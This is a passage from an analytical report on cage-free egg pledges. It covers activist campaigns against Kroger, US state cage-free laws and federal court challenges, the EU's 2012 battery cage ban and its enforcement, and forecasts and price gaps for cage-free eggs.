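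The 2026 campaign is much bigger. CityBeat, a Cincinnati newspaper, reported that Animal Equality protested outside the headquarters every day with drums and whistles, for an hour and a half as staff arrived in the morning and two hours as they left in the afternoon. Animal Equality (2026) reported that after months of this, a city councilmember and about 15 residents and business owners met with the group, and the councilmember affirmed its right to protest. On 23 September, eight activists chained themselves to the entrance, and police arrested them and a ninth who was acting as a mediator. The group held a press conference the next day at its new Cincinnati office.

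Animal Equality has also targeted Kroger's leaders individually. Its activists questioned the chief executive, Greg Foran, on camera and confronted a director in New York on the day Kroger was meeting investors there. In November the group turned to another Kroger leader, Keith Dailey. *Kroger's reputation is on Keith's watch* (2026) asks supporters to contact him about the company's public image.

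Other groups have picked different targets within the company. Mercy For Animals launched local campaigns in two big Kroger markets in July (Bohrson (2026), in *Atlanta and Chicago Press Kroger to Restore Its Cage-Free Commitment*). The Humane League is campaigning against Harris Teeter, an upmarket chain that Kroger owns, and running television ads in the chain's home city, Charlotte. Harris Teeter has its own headquarters and about 250 stores, and The Humane League argues that it depends on a reputation for quality. It may be easier to persuade than Kroger, but a victory there would affect far fewer hens. The Humane League attributes 1.5 million caged hens to Harris Teeter's broken promise, while Animal Equality estimates up to 12 million a year for Kroger as a whole.

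By early November, Kroger had not restored its pledge. The company says it welcomes "respectful, constructive dialogue", while Animal Equality says it has repeatedly asked for a meeting and received no answer. Kroger may not consider this campaign respectful.

Kroger and the campaigners are closer on the numbers than the protests suggest. Kroger's target of 70% by 2030 is the same as Ahold Delhaize's. Kroger could match the agreement campaigners praised in March without moving faster before 2030, but it would have to set a date for the remaining 30% and publish milestones leading up to it.

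### What a second campaign costs

The groups do not appear to have published the cost of either campaign. Both clearly took far more work per company than the first wave, when fewer than 50 full-time advocates won more than 300 American pledges. Several groups worked on the Ahold Delhaize campaign for a year. If ten people attend the Kroger protests on the five-day schedule CityBeat described, they spend a total of 175 hours a week there, about as much as four full-time employees work.

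Second campaigns are probably harder because companies have to do more to end them. A company could end the first campaign by announcing a pledge and putting off the expense. To end the second, it has to stop selling cheap eggs, and it knows from its own sales how many customers buy them. The companies that found the change easy have also already made it, so the most difficult targets remain.

Campaigners do have one new advantage, because a broken promise is easy to explain. A shopper with no opinion about hen housing may still object to a company that didn't do what it promised to do by 2025.

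A second campaign can be worth the effort when the target is a large grocer. Even the lower estimate for Ahold Delhaize, 5 million hens, is more than the 3.3 million affected by the 85 global companies that reported progress in 2024. But campaigners had already claimed many of these hens as a success when the original pledges were made. Mercy For Animals (2016) said that Kroger's original pledge would "spare countless hens a life of suffering", and listed Harris Teeter among the chains covered. To estimate the cost of getting these hens out of cages, a donor would need to add the costs of both campaigns and count the hens once.

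### Can the threat stay credible?

A threat to campaign works best when companies believe that the group will carry it out and persist. The Ahold Delhaize campaign showed that the groups could keep up the pressure for a year. Opening an office in Cincinnati signals to Kroger that they plan to stay, since a group that planned to leave after a few weeks would not need one. If the groups give up on Kroger, other grocers will learn that they can wait out a campaign.

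Companies could also conclude from Ahold Delhaize's example that they can safely delay. It missed two deadlines, took seven more years and received public praise. A grocer that expects similar treatment has little reason to hurry before its deadline, because it can offer a plan once the protests start. Campaigners had few better options by 2026, because the original date had already passed. They could discourage other companies from delaying by responding quickly if Ahold Delhaize misses its 2026 sales target, but that would take staff away from their work on Kroger.

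The groups seem able to run full campaigns against only two or three large American grocers at a time. They focused on Ahold Delhaize for most of 2025, and in 2026 they have divided their effort among Kroger, its subsidiary and, until April, Target. Seven of the grocers that Vox reviewed in March were far behind or published no figures. If each campaign took a year, the groups would need until 2033 to target all seven one at a time, or until 2030 to target them two at a time, assuming none held out longer than Ahold Delhaize.

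Settlements without a long campaign would shorten that list, so the groups have a reason to name their next targets in advance. *The Humane League Marks Major Win As Ahold Delhaize Advances Cage-Free Sourcing* (Wagner, 2026) did this by calling on Kroger and Target to follow. If campaigners can run only one campaign and threaten seven grocers equally, each grocer has a one-in-seven chance of being targeted and may decide to wait. If they name one grocer as the next target, that grocer has a much stronger reason to negotiate, and if it does, they can move on to another.

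Walmart would be the biggest win for campaigners, but it may also be able to hold out the longest. Most of the smaller companies that missed their 2025 deadline will probably never face protests at their offices, because each buys too few eggs to justify a year of campaigners' work.

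## State laws that require what companies had promised

Campaigners can protest against only a few companies at a time, but a state law applies to every company that sells eggs in the state. Ten US states have passed laws that require cage-free housing for laying hens, and eight also ban the sale of eggs from hens caged in other states. These laws back up the pledges by requiring part of what companies had promised voluntarily. The table's dates come from Humane World for Animals' *State Farm Animal Protection Laws* (2025), except Arizona's new date, which comes from ASPCA's *Farm Animal Confinement Bans by State*.

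| State | Passed | Cage-free rule takes effect | Bans sale of caged eggs from other states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 2018 | January 2022 | Yes |
| Massachusetts | 2016, strengthened 2021 | January 2022 | Yes |
| Nevada | 2021 | January 2024 | Yes |
| Oregon | 2019 | January 2024 | Yes |
| Washington | 2019 | January 2024 | Yes |
| Michigan | 2019 | December 2024 | Yes |
| Colorado | 2020 | January 2025 | Yes |
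| Arizona | 2022 | 2034, postponed from 2025 | Yes |
| Rhode Island | 2018, updated 2024 | 2030 | No |
| Utah | 2021, updated 2024 | 2030, postponed from 2025 | No |
| Ohio | 2011 | None; bans new battery cages only | No |

Some counts give eleven states because they include Ohio, which stopped farmers from installing new battery cages but still allows other kinds of cage. The Humane League leaves Ohio out and counts ten. The USDA article *Farm Animal Welfare Policies Cover Breeding Sows, Veal Calves, or Laying Hens* (Ufer 2023) also counts ten, but it includes Ohio and omits Arizona.

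Several states, including California, first required more space for hens and later banned cages. According to Penn State (2023), a 2008 California ballot measure required that, from 2015, hens be able to turn around and stretch their limbs. A 2010 law applied the same standard to eggs from other states. In 2018 voters passed Proposition 12, which required one square foot per hen from 2020 and cage-free housing from 2022.

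### Banning cages and banning caged eggs

A ban on cages applies only to farms in the state. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, cited by Ufer, estimated that these laws raise local producers' costs by as much as 20%. If shops there can still sell caged eggs, they can buy cheaper ones from elsewhere. Local farmers then lose business, and the hens may live in cages in another state. Utah's law has this weakness because, according to United Egg Producers' *State Hen Housing Summary* (2023), it does not cover sales. One stated aim of the sales bans was to protect local farmers from this competition.

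A sales ban also removes the main disadvantage of keeping a pledge, the risk of losing shoppers to competitors that sell cheaper caged eggs. Under the ban, even companies that never made a pledge can't sell them.

Sales bans also benefit producers. Egg farmers had refused to build barns for pledges they regarded as informal, and banks wanted long-term contracts. Under a ban, farmers know that every carton sold in the state after a certain date must be cage-free, whichever shop sells it.

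But a sales ban does not make a producer convert all its barns. A company in Iowa can house some hens cage-free for California and keep the rest in cages for Texas. The bans also differ in what they cover. Massachusetts added egg products in 2021, while Nevada's law applies to shell eggs. In Colorado, farms with 3,000 hens or fewer are exempt, according to The Sopris Sun, a local newspaper.

### How much of the change came from laws

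Ufer estimated that by 2026 more than 23% of Americans would live in states with sales bans. The estimate omits Arizona, which has postponed its ban, so it covers the seven states where a ban is now in force. A USDA Economic Research Service summary puts the share at nearly 25%. The laws about farms cover fewer hens. Ufer expected them to apply to nearly 14% of the national flock by 2026, but that figure includes Utah and Rhode Island, where they do not yet apply.

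If people in the seven states eat an average number of eggs, all of them cage-free, they need roughly 23% of the country's hens. In May 2026, 48% of hens were cage-free, so sales bans could account for almost half of the cage-free flock. The remaining cage-free hens, 25% of the country's total, would supply the 77% of Americans who live in other states, so about 32% of the eggs there would be cage-free.

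It is harder to say how much of the increase the laws caused, because companies might have switched in the seven states anyway. The cage-free share of the national flock rose by 42 percentage points, from 6% in 2014 to 48%. There are two simple ways to estimate what would have happened without the laws:

- If the seven states would have reached 32%, like the rest of the country, the laws added about 16 points, or 38% of the increase.
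- If they would have stayed at 6%, the laws added about 22 points, or roughly half of it.

Pledges and ordinary demand would then explain between half and three-fifths of the increase. This estimate may overstate the laws' effect, because some of them exempt liquid eggs, or understate it, because a cage-free farm in Michigan can sell its eggs in states without a ban. The pledges explain only part of that remainder, since some shoppers chose cage-free eggs without any pledge, and organic farms, which cannot use cages, had more than 4.5% of the country's hens in 2019.

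The timing suggests that the pledges had a substantial effect. By Ufer's figures, the cage-free share rose from 12.9% in 2017 to 24% at the end of 2021, just before the first two cage-free sales bans took effect. Some producers were already preparing for those bans, so this growth was not entirely independent of the laws. But according to Faunalytics, the study of 44 countries accounted for legislation and still found a link between pledges and cage-free housing.

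### Delays when eggs were scarce

When bird flu pushed up egg prices, some states relaxed their laws. Nevada let a state official suspend its cage-free rule during a national supply problem. UEP Certified's *Nevada Creates Mechanism to Suspend Cage-free Law* (2026) reports that the suspension began on 20 February 2025 and lasted 120 days. The rule then came back into force.

Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, went much further and postponed the state's requirement from 2025 to 2034. Legislators passed a bill to abolish it, but Hobbs vetoed the bill, according to ASPCA's *What Lawmakers Did for Farm Animals in 2025*. Utah and Rhode Island had passed laws in 2024 that set their deadlines at 2030. Colorado kept its date but told inspectors to work with shops that had supply problems, and to remove eggs from the shelves only if there was a recall or a health concern.

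Laws can be delayed too, but the sales bans have held up better than the pledges. Seven of the eight bans were in force in late 2026, while companies had met probably about three in ten of the pledges due in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because a law can be in force without every shop obeying it. Still, Arizona had to announce its delay and set a new date, whereas a company can quietly delete its pledge from its website.

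### Challenges in court

The pork industry brought the first major challenge to reach the Supreme Court. Proposition 12 also bans the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, and most of California's pork comes from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the industry argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere, violating the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to interfere with trade between them. The Court ruled against the industry in 2023. Egg sales bans work the same way, so the decision protects them too. In June 2025 the Court refused to hear another challenge from Iowa pork producers, according to DTN's *Trump DOJ Targets California Egg Laws* (2025).

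The federal government then tried a different argument. On 9 July 2025 the Justice Department sued California, claiming that its egg rules raised prices and conflicted with the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970. The act bars states from setting their own standards for the "quality, condition, weight, quantity, or grade" of eggs traded between states. The dispute is over whether a rule about the hen's housing is a rule about the quality or condition of the egg. Groups defending the law pointed out that the first Trump administration had argued in 2018 that the act did not override California's 2010 egg law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*.

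So far the courts have ruled only on whether the government can bring these cases. A plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", which means showing that the law has harmed it. In March 2026, Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the California case because the government had not shown such harm. *Order re* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026) explains that the government had not claimed to take part in the egg market, and that the mere existence of an invalid state law would not injure it. Scarsi let the government file a new complaint, which it did two weeks later.

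In early October, a judge in California refused to dismiss the new version but allowed the state to appeal immediately on standing (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). That month, a judge in Michigan dismissed a similar case against that state's law for lack of standing, without deciding whether the law conflicts with the federal act (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*).

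Even if the government loses on standing, a producer that wants to sell caged eggs in California might be able to make the same argument. In his order, Scarsi interpreted provisions like the one in the egg act as giving rights to private businesses, so the producer could have a better claim to standing than the Justice Department.

### The bill in Congress

Congress could override the state laws without waiting for the courts. In 2026, the House passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting welfare standards for livestock raised elsewhere. The Senate's version and the compromise text that negotiators released on 6 December both left the act out, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Congress had until 11 December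 to pass the bill.

Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) presents this as a victory for hens as well as pigs and calves, and counts it as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override state protections. But the original bill would not have overturned the egg laws, because U.S. Congress' *Save Our Bacon Act* (2025) excludes animals raised mainly for egg production. The bill would have mattered more for broilers, since it covers animals raised for slaughter. For example, a state could not have required chicken from other states to meet the Better Chicken Commitment.

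### Did the pledges help pass the laws?

Most of the cage-free laws came after the main wave of pledges. Massachusetts voters approved theirs in November 2016, and the other nine states followed between 2018 and 2022. Pledges may have made these laws easier to pass, because a company that has promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens has less reason to oppose a ban. It may want one, so that its competitors have to pay the same costs.

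The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Humane World Action Fund credits "corporate foodservice interests" with helping to defeat the Save Our Bacon Act, but doesn't name the companies or say whether they had made pledges. Humane World for Animals worked on both pledges and state laws, so its campaigning could explain why the laws followed the pledges, even if the pledges had no effect on legislators.

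Egg producers have also defended the laws. The Association of California Egg Farmers joined the federal case on California's side. In Michigan, an industry representative said that all eggs produced in the state were already cage-free (Heslip, 2026, *Trump administration's challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed*). Farmers who have paid for new barns do not want to compete with cheaper caged eggs from other states, whether they built the barns because of a pledge or a law. Their support therefore shows that these laws give producers a reason to defend them, but not that pledges helped to pass them.

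Some laws also came before the pledges and made them easier to keep. When McDonald's made its promise, for example, its first large supplier, Herbruck's, was already converting barns to comply with Michigan's 2009 law.

### Did the laws rescue the pledges?

Laws may account for much of the progress at companies that missed their deadlines. Cage-free eggs make up 30.4% of shell-egg sales at Walmart's US stores, but Walmart does not publish a breakdown by state. If it sold 23% of its eggs in the seven states that ban sales of eggs from caged hens, matching their share of the population, only about 10% of its eggs elsewhere would be cage-free. If those states made up only 15% of its sales, the figure elsewhere would be 18%. In either case, the law would have required a large part of Walmart's progress.

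State sales bans make a company's national cage-free percentage a poor measure of how hard it has tried. A grocer with many stores in California can report a higher figure than one that operates only in Texas, even if neither has done anything to keep its pledge. Trackers could correct for this by asking companies for their cage-free share in states without a sales ban.

The laws have helped hens, but they have not been enough to get most of the national pledges kept. Walmart and Kroger are still far short of 100% cage-free because they can sell caged eggs in most of the country. During a shortage, sales bans can even make pledges harder to keep in states without bans by drawing cage-free eggs away from them.

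### Can a broken pledge be deceptive advertising?

US consumer-protection laws generally prohibit claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their purchase. A pledge is harder to challenge than a label because it is about what a company will do in the future. A promise that the company meant to keep but later broke was not necessarily deceptive when made. A challenger would normally have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it.

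The wording of many pledges also protects the companies. A court might find, for example, that Walmart never promised a definite result, because its pledge included conditions. A shopper who sues usually also has to show that the claim caused them a loss, which would be difficult for the many customers who don't know whether their grocery store made a pledge.

Disputes over eggs have tended to concern what shoppers see on a carton or in a store. Consumers in California and New York, for example, accused the company behind the Happy Egg brand of misleading them by claiming that its hens were "pasture raised on over 8 acres". In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the certification that had let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *Happy Egg Breaks 'Pasture Raised' False Ad Class At 9th Circ*. Group lawsuits matter because each buyer's loss is too small to be worth a lawyer's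 time. Someone who overpaid by $2 a week would lose $104 in a year, but 100,000 such buyers would lose $10.4 million.

Public officials can act without recruiting thousands of shoppers. But the Michigan attorney general's letter to Kroger and the Humane Society's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Costco both concerned how the companies presented their eggs, not missed deadlines.

A pledge could be easier to challenge if a company keeps advertising it after abandoning it. If managers decide to stop at 70% compliance but the company's website still promises 100%, a customer could argue that the page is now misleading. The company could avoid that risk by updating the page or deleting the pledge.

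## The EU battery cage ban and the states that missed it

When the European Union's ban on battery cages took effect on 1 January 2012, 13 of its 27 member states were not ready, although they had known the date for more than twelve years. The egg industry had at least as long to prepare for the ban as food companies later gave themselves to meet their 2025 pledges, so comparing the two records shows what difference it made that the ban was law.

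### What the ban required

The ban is part of *Council Directive 1999/74/EC*, which EU member states' governments agreed in July 1999. As a directive, it requires member states to write its rules into national law and enforce them on farms. It sets different rules for three kinds of housing.

| Housing | Main requirements | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery cages | 550 square centimetres per hen from 2003 | No new ones from 2003; banned from 2012 |
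| Enriched cages | 750 square centimetres per hen, a nest, litter and 15 cm of perch | Legal |
| Barns, aviaries and free range | At most nine hens per square metre of usable space, with nests, litter and perches | Legal |

A farmer could therefore comply by buying bigger cages. The extra 200 square centimetres per hen is about a third of a sheet of letter paper. Farms with fewer than 350 hens were exempt, and governments could set stricter rules.

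Some governments were late from the start. The Commission, the EU's executive, took Austria, Belgium, Greece and Italy to court for not putting the directive into national law by 2002, according to Just Food's *Four countries taken to court over welfare of laying hens*. The ban on new battery cages from 2003 should have made the full ban in 2012 easier to meet, because every cage still in use by then would have been at least nine years old. But in January 2008 the Commission found that producers in most member states had made very little progress, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation.

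Some farmers expected that the ban would never take effect. Animal Welfare and Trade's *Greece and Italy taken to EU Court of Justice over battery cages* reports that farmers' organisations and politicians, especially in southern Europe, were telling them that exemptions were coming. This hope had some basis, because the directive required the Commission to review the rules by 2005 and propose changes. Farmers who bought new cages early therefore risked buying ones that the revised rules would not allow.

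### Who missed the deadline

In April 2011, nine months before the ban, more than a third of the EU's hens were still in battery cages, according to Commission data in eFeedLink's *Thirteen EU countries face possible cage ban charges* (2012). That October, John Dalli, the commissioner responsible, admitted that many countries would be late. Several had sent no figures, and Spain had asked for an extension to 2014, according to *Eggs from 'conventional cages'* (de Brún, 2011), a European Parliament member's question to the Commission.

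The European Commission's press release of 26 January, *Commission urges 13 Member States to implement ban on laying hen cages* (2012), listed the 13 late countries. Five were in the east (Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Latvia), and the others were France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal, Italy, Greece and Cyprus. Two weeks earlier, Poultry World's *14 EU member states fail to meet hen welfare deadline* (2012) had also listed Malta. Compassion in World Farming (2012) reported that the Commission estimated about 46 million of the EU's 363 million hens, or 13%, were still in banned cages.

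The true number was probably a little higher. ARC2020's *12 EU States fail to comply with hen welfare standards* gives a Commission figure of nearly 50 million hens, or one in seven, almost five months after the deadline. Farmers were converting or closing during those months, so the total is unlikely to have risen, and the January estimate probably missed some farms. Even so, about 86% of hens were in legal housing when the ban began. If the April 2011 figure is right, farmers had emptied well over half of the remaining battery cages in nine months.

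### From warning letters to the Court

The European Commission began checking how governments planned to enforce the ban before the deadline, and 23 had sent it their plans by March 2011, according to its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution* (2011). Parliament had also asked for a public list of producers and retailers that broke the rules, but the Commission refused, partly to protect personal information.

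The Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to the Court of Justice, but it must first send a letter of formal notice, which asks the government to explain itself, and then a "reasoned opinion", which is a final warning. Governments had two months to answer each.

| Date | Step | Governments involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2012 | Formal notice | 13 |
| June 2012 | Reasoned opinion | 10 |
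| April 2013 | Decision to go to court | Italy and Greece |
| May 2014 | Judgment | Italy |
| September 2014 | Judgment | Greece |

Of the 13 late states, only Romania had taken adequate measures by April 2012, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2012). Bulgaria and Latvia had also dropped off the list by June, when the European Commission (2012) sent its final warnings. Farmers Weekly's *Greece and Italy face charges on hen welfare* reported that only Italy and Greece were still breaking the rules a year after that first group of letters expired. The other 11 had thus complied within about 16 months of the deadline.

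Italy had the bigger problem of the two. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell’Unione europea* (2014) records that Italy reported 17.3 million hens still in battery cages on 435 farms in April 2012. In December, 11.7 million remained on 239 farms. Italy argued that it had banned the cages in a 2003 law and that the number of illegal farms kept falling. It also said its authorities had been unable to penalise farms in time and could not in practice enforce the ban before July 2013. Yet Italy only began to legislate on penalties for these farms in the spring of 2013, more than a decade after the directive required governments to have any necessary penalties in place.

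The Court rejected the defence. It held that a directive binds a government to the result and the date, and that it makes no difference whether a failure comes from intent, negligence or technical difficulty. Walmart's pledge was conditional on supply, affordability and demand, and those conditions would have excused much of Italy's failure. By the last round of written arguments, Italy said only one illegal farm was left, in the Veneto region, and that it was the subject of a separate court case.

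Greece had far fewer hens in battery cages, nearly 800,000 in June 2013 by its own count (Schotman, *Griekenland overtreedt legbatterijverbod*), but it took longer to phase them out. Compassion in World Farming was still accusing it of openly defying the ban when the Court ruled in September 2014. By September 2016 all member states were complying, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016). The last battery cages were therefore removed between two years eight months and four years eight months after the deadline.

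Neither country paid a fine. The Court ordered each to pay the costs of its case, and the Commission had not asked for more, according to Farmers Weekly's *Greece guilty of flouting hen welfare rules*. Under EU procedure, the Court could normally fine a government only in a second case, after the government had ignored the first judgment. In its 2016 report, the Commission called its enforcement effective. It was assessing its own work, but the list of late countries did shrink at every stage.

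### What happened to the illegal eggs

Hens in banned cages kept laying tens of millions of eggs a day, and governments had to decide what to do with the eggs. Destroying them would have been wasteful, and closing every illegal farm at once would have meant killing millions of hens. In autumn 2011, Dalli raised the possibility of using the eggs in processed foods such as pasta and ready meals. Compassion in World Farming objected in *EU Illegal Eggs a Major Concern* (2011) that this would let producers who had ignored the deadline keep selling.

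Another idea was a "gentleman's agreement" to keep illegal eggs in the country that produced them. The Commission dropped the formal agreement in November 2011, although many of the late countries supported the principle, according to Paice (2011), a statement by the British farming minister. Italy did limit the eggs to its own market, and the Commission accepted that this had reduced the harm. In the Czech Republic, which relied on Polish eggs, imports stopped almost immediately after the EU warned governments against allowing the trade, ARC2020 reported.

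Britain considered banning the imports. In a parliamentary debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Welfare of Laying Hens Directive* (2011), the Conservative MP Anne McIntosh quoted a letter in which Dalli said governments had "the power and the duty" to keep illegal products off their markets. Paice replied that the Commission had privately and publicly ruled out a trade ban. EU law allowed import restrictions to protect health, but probably not to protect animal welfare. Inspectors also could not reliably trace every egg to a type of cage, so Britain would have had to block all eggs from a country that missed the deadline, including those from farmers who had complied.

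Instead, British inspectors examined imported eggs under ultraviolet light, which can show marks left by the cage floor. If a batch looked suspicious, they asked the exporting country how the hens had been kept. Eggs from illegal cages could not be sold as class A, the grade sold in shops, but a loophole in the marketing rules let factories use them. Liquid and powdered egg, about 9% of Britain's supply, was even harder to trace.

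So the government turned to voluntary promises. Tesco, Sainsbury's, McDonald's and other companies guaranteed not to buy eggs from battery cages, and most British egg processors agreed not to use them. Buyers had to uphold the legal standard in the part of the market where officials could not enforce it. This was an easier promise than going cage-free, because most British farms already complied and it still allowed eggs from enriched cages.

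### The farmers who had paid on time

British producers had spent about £400 million on new housing, or £25 a hen, by Paice's figures, and now had to compete with farmers who had spent nothing. The European Parliament had warned in 2010 that any delay would penalise producers who had already invested, according to its summary of the resolution. Italy ended up paying only legal costs, an outcome NFU Scotland criticised in *Italy Fine a Slap in the Face for Scottish Egg Producers*.

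A farmer could gain financially by complying late. For example, at £25 a hen, a farm with 50,000 hens would need £1.25 million for new housing. If it borrowed at 5% a year, waiting 18 months would save about £94,000 in interest, and the farm could sell cheaper eggs in the meantime. Only penalties on the farm itself, rather than a fine on the national government, could take back those gains, which is why it mattered that Italy was slow to legislate for such penalties.

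American egg producers made a similar complaint after they built cage-free barns and retailers would not buy the eggs. The European farmers' disadvantage mostly ended by 2013, though, because their competitors eventually had to make the same investment.

### How the ban compares with the pledges

| | EU battery cage ban | Cage-free pledges due in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully compliant around the deadline | 14 of 27 countries (52%) | Probably about three in ten pledges |
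| Compliant by volume | About 86% of hens | At most 64% of the eggs US companies had promised |
| Time to close the gap | 11 of 13 late countries within about 16 months; all by September 2016 | Still open, with some new deadlines as late as 2035 |
| Where the gap ended | No legal battery cages, but many hens in enriched cages | Some companies cage-free; others with later dates or no pledge |

In the first row, a country fails even if only a few of its farms were late, just as trackers count a company's pledge as unfulfilled if it reaches only 95%. On that strict measure the ban did better than the 2025 pledges, though not by a huge margin. Compassion in World Farming later found that companies had fulfilled 48% of the 2025 pledges it tracked, very close to the ban's 52%. Pledges with earlier deadlines did much better than either the ban or the 2025 pledges.

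The larger difference is that governments could not postpone their own deadline or withdraw from the directive. The Commission refused when Spain asked for two more years, whereas Kroger and Ahold Delhaize gave themselves more time and dozens of companies withdrew their pledges. The Commission also kept its attention on compliance after the deadline had passed.

But the ban also required less than a cage-free pledge. Many farmers bought enriched cages, the cheapest housing the law allowed. Compassion in World Farming (2015) reported that almost 60% of Europe's hens were still in cages. None of those hens would have counted towards a cage-free pledge. If the directive had required cage-free housing by 2012, more farmers would probably have missed the date, and more governments might have fought for a delay.

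The share of hens in cages kept falling after the ban had done its work. By 2025 it was 34.5%, or 135.2 million hens, according to Commission figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). The directive's minimum had not changed, so it cannot explain this second decline. Egg labels, stricter national laws and the pledges are the likelier causes, and European companies kept more of their pledges than companies elsewhere. (Britain's departure from the EU also affects the comparison slightly.)

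### The promised ban on all cages

In June 2021 the Commission promised to propose, by the end of 2023, a law ending cages for hens and several other farm animals. It was responding to End the Cage Age, a citizens' initiative with about 1.4 million signatures. The Commission missed that deadline. When campaigners asked for a new one, it said it needed more time to prepare and consult, according to *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (Apelblat, 2026).

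The initiative's organisers sued the Commission in March 2024. At the hearing two years later, the Commission argued that its timeline had been indicative, not binding, as The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reported. Food companies had described their own missed deadlines in much the same way. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the rules on citizens' initiatives by failing to publish a new timeline.

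The ruling does not oblige the Commission to propose a ban. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the Commission must give a timeline only as long as it still intends to act. The Commission could therefore end that duty by abandoning the plan, though it would have to do so openly. The institute also worries that the Commission will now avoid giving dates when it answers future initiatives.

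A proposal for hens seems close. The Commission's livestock strategy, published in July 2026, promised new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). The Commission's 2027 work programme mentions neither set of rules, which is more worrying for pigs because the proposal for hens was due before 2027 began. FarmingUK reported in November that the Commission was expected to present the poultry rules on 9 December.

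A leaked draft would require new or refurbished egg farms to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing cage farms would have 12 years, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. According to the draft, the changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. The draft would also apply comparable welfare rules to imported poultry products, which could keep producers outside the EU from undercutting EU farmers.

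Campaigners welcomed the draft but called 12 years "far too long", since nearly two-thirds of EU hens are already cage-free. The long transition would suit farmers who bought enriched cages to meet the last ban, because cages installed in 2011 would be 29 years old by 2040 and few farmers would have to scrap cages with much useful life left. Britain is considering a faster phase-out, with no new enriched cages from January 2027 and none at all from January 2032. The Commission could still change the EU draft, and Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on it.

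## Why companies keep or drop a pledge when pressure fades

In 2019, six years before most of the deadlines, two writers saw reasons to doubt that companies would keep their pledges.

Bollard listed several warning signs. Marriott and Burger King had postponed earlier pledges, some egg producers had stopped converting their barns, and Publix was already warning that weak demand might keep it from reaching its goal. Bollard thought retailers were the main problem, since they accounted for 81% of the eggs covered by pledges. He still expected cages to disappear. Cage-free eggs cost about 36% more to produce but sold for two to three times the price of caged eggs, and he thought that markup would shrink as cage-free eggs became normal.

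In *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?*, Šimčikas argued that grocers had made their pledges when shoppers were buying unusually many cage-free eggs, because the 2015 bird flu outbreak had made ordinary eggs almost as expensive. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many shoppers went back to them and producers cut their building plans. Šimčikas also worried that if many pledges failed in the same year, each company would get less bad publicity.

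Neither writer gave his own figure for how many pledges companies would keep, but both quoted other people's. The table compares those figures with the results and adds a later forecast by egg producers.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders Pledge, which advises donors, on eggs | 60% chance that companies follow through | 64% of pledges due by 2025 |
| Founders Pledge on broilers | 30% chance | 6% of pledges due by 2025 |
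| Karolina Sarek of Charity Entrepreneurship, on new animal welfare pledges | Just under half of companies | 48% of the 2025 egg pledges that Compassion in World Farming tracked |
| Large US egg producers, 2019 | Most hens still caged in 2025 | 54% caged at the end of 2025 |
| US egg producers, in the 2023 study by Caputo and colleagues | 51% cage-free by January 2026 | About 46% |

Founders Pledge's estimate for eggs was close, partly by luck. The 64% combines the early pledges, which companies mostly kept, with the 2025 pledges, which they mostly didn't. Sarek's estimate fits the 2025 pledges better. She based it partly on the record of four large food companies, which had kept only about half of their social responsibility pledges since 2000.

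Bollard was right about retailers and the direction of change. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share of hens at about 48% in May 2026, up from 20% when he wrote. He was too hopeful about prices. Šimčikas was right that producers would build too slowly. He also passed on doubts about whether they could afford to build, but Bollard and Buckland report that producers were making record profits by 2025.

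### How much more cage-free eggs cost

Estimates of the price difference range from 19 cents a dozen to well over a dollar, because they measure different things.

| What is compared | Difference per dozen | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of production, 2025 | 19 cents | Bollard and Buckland |
| Average premium | 21–23 cents | Faunalytics |
| Advertised prices, 22 August 2025 | 53 cents | USDA |
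| Advertised prices, 27 March 2026 | 52 cents | USDA |
| Advertised prices, 17 July 2026 | $1.63 | USDA |
| Cheapest cartons at a Target in Chicago, June 2025 | $1.70 | Bollard and Buckland |

The 19-cent difference is consistent with other cost data. The national Farm Bureau cites a production cost of about 79 cents a dozen for conventional eggs in April 2026. Adding 19 cents would make cage-free eggs 24% more expensive to produce, close to The Humane League's figure of 25%. Faunalytics describes its 21 to 23 cents as the extra amount shoppers pay, but that figure is much closer to the difference in production costs than to the price difference in most stores.

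Grocers' markups probably explain much of the rest. In June 2025, Target's cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69 in Chicago and $2.99 in Michigan, where shops may not sell caged eggs. Target charged the same $2.99 for caged eggs in Chicago. A trade analysis, *Comparing Cage-Free Demand This Thanksgiving to Last*, found a few chains selling cage-free eggs for under $1.50, about 50 cents less than conventional eggs cost in many other regions.

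It makes sense for a grocer to sell both caged and cage-free eggs. In one American study that Faunalytics cites, 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, 26% would pay $2.51 more a dozen and 19% would pay $3.74 more. A shop that sells both kinds can keep the first group with cheap caged eggs and charge the others a premium.

### What it costs to break a pledge

A company deciding whether to keep its pledge can compare two costs:

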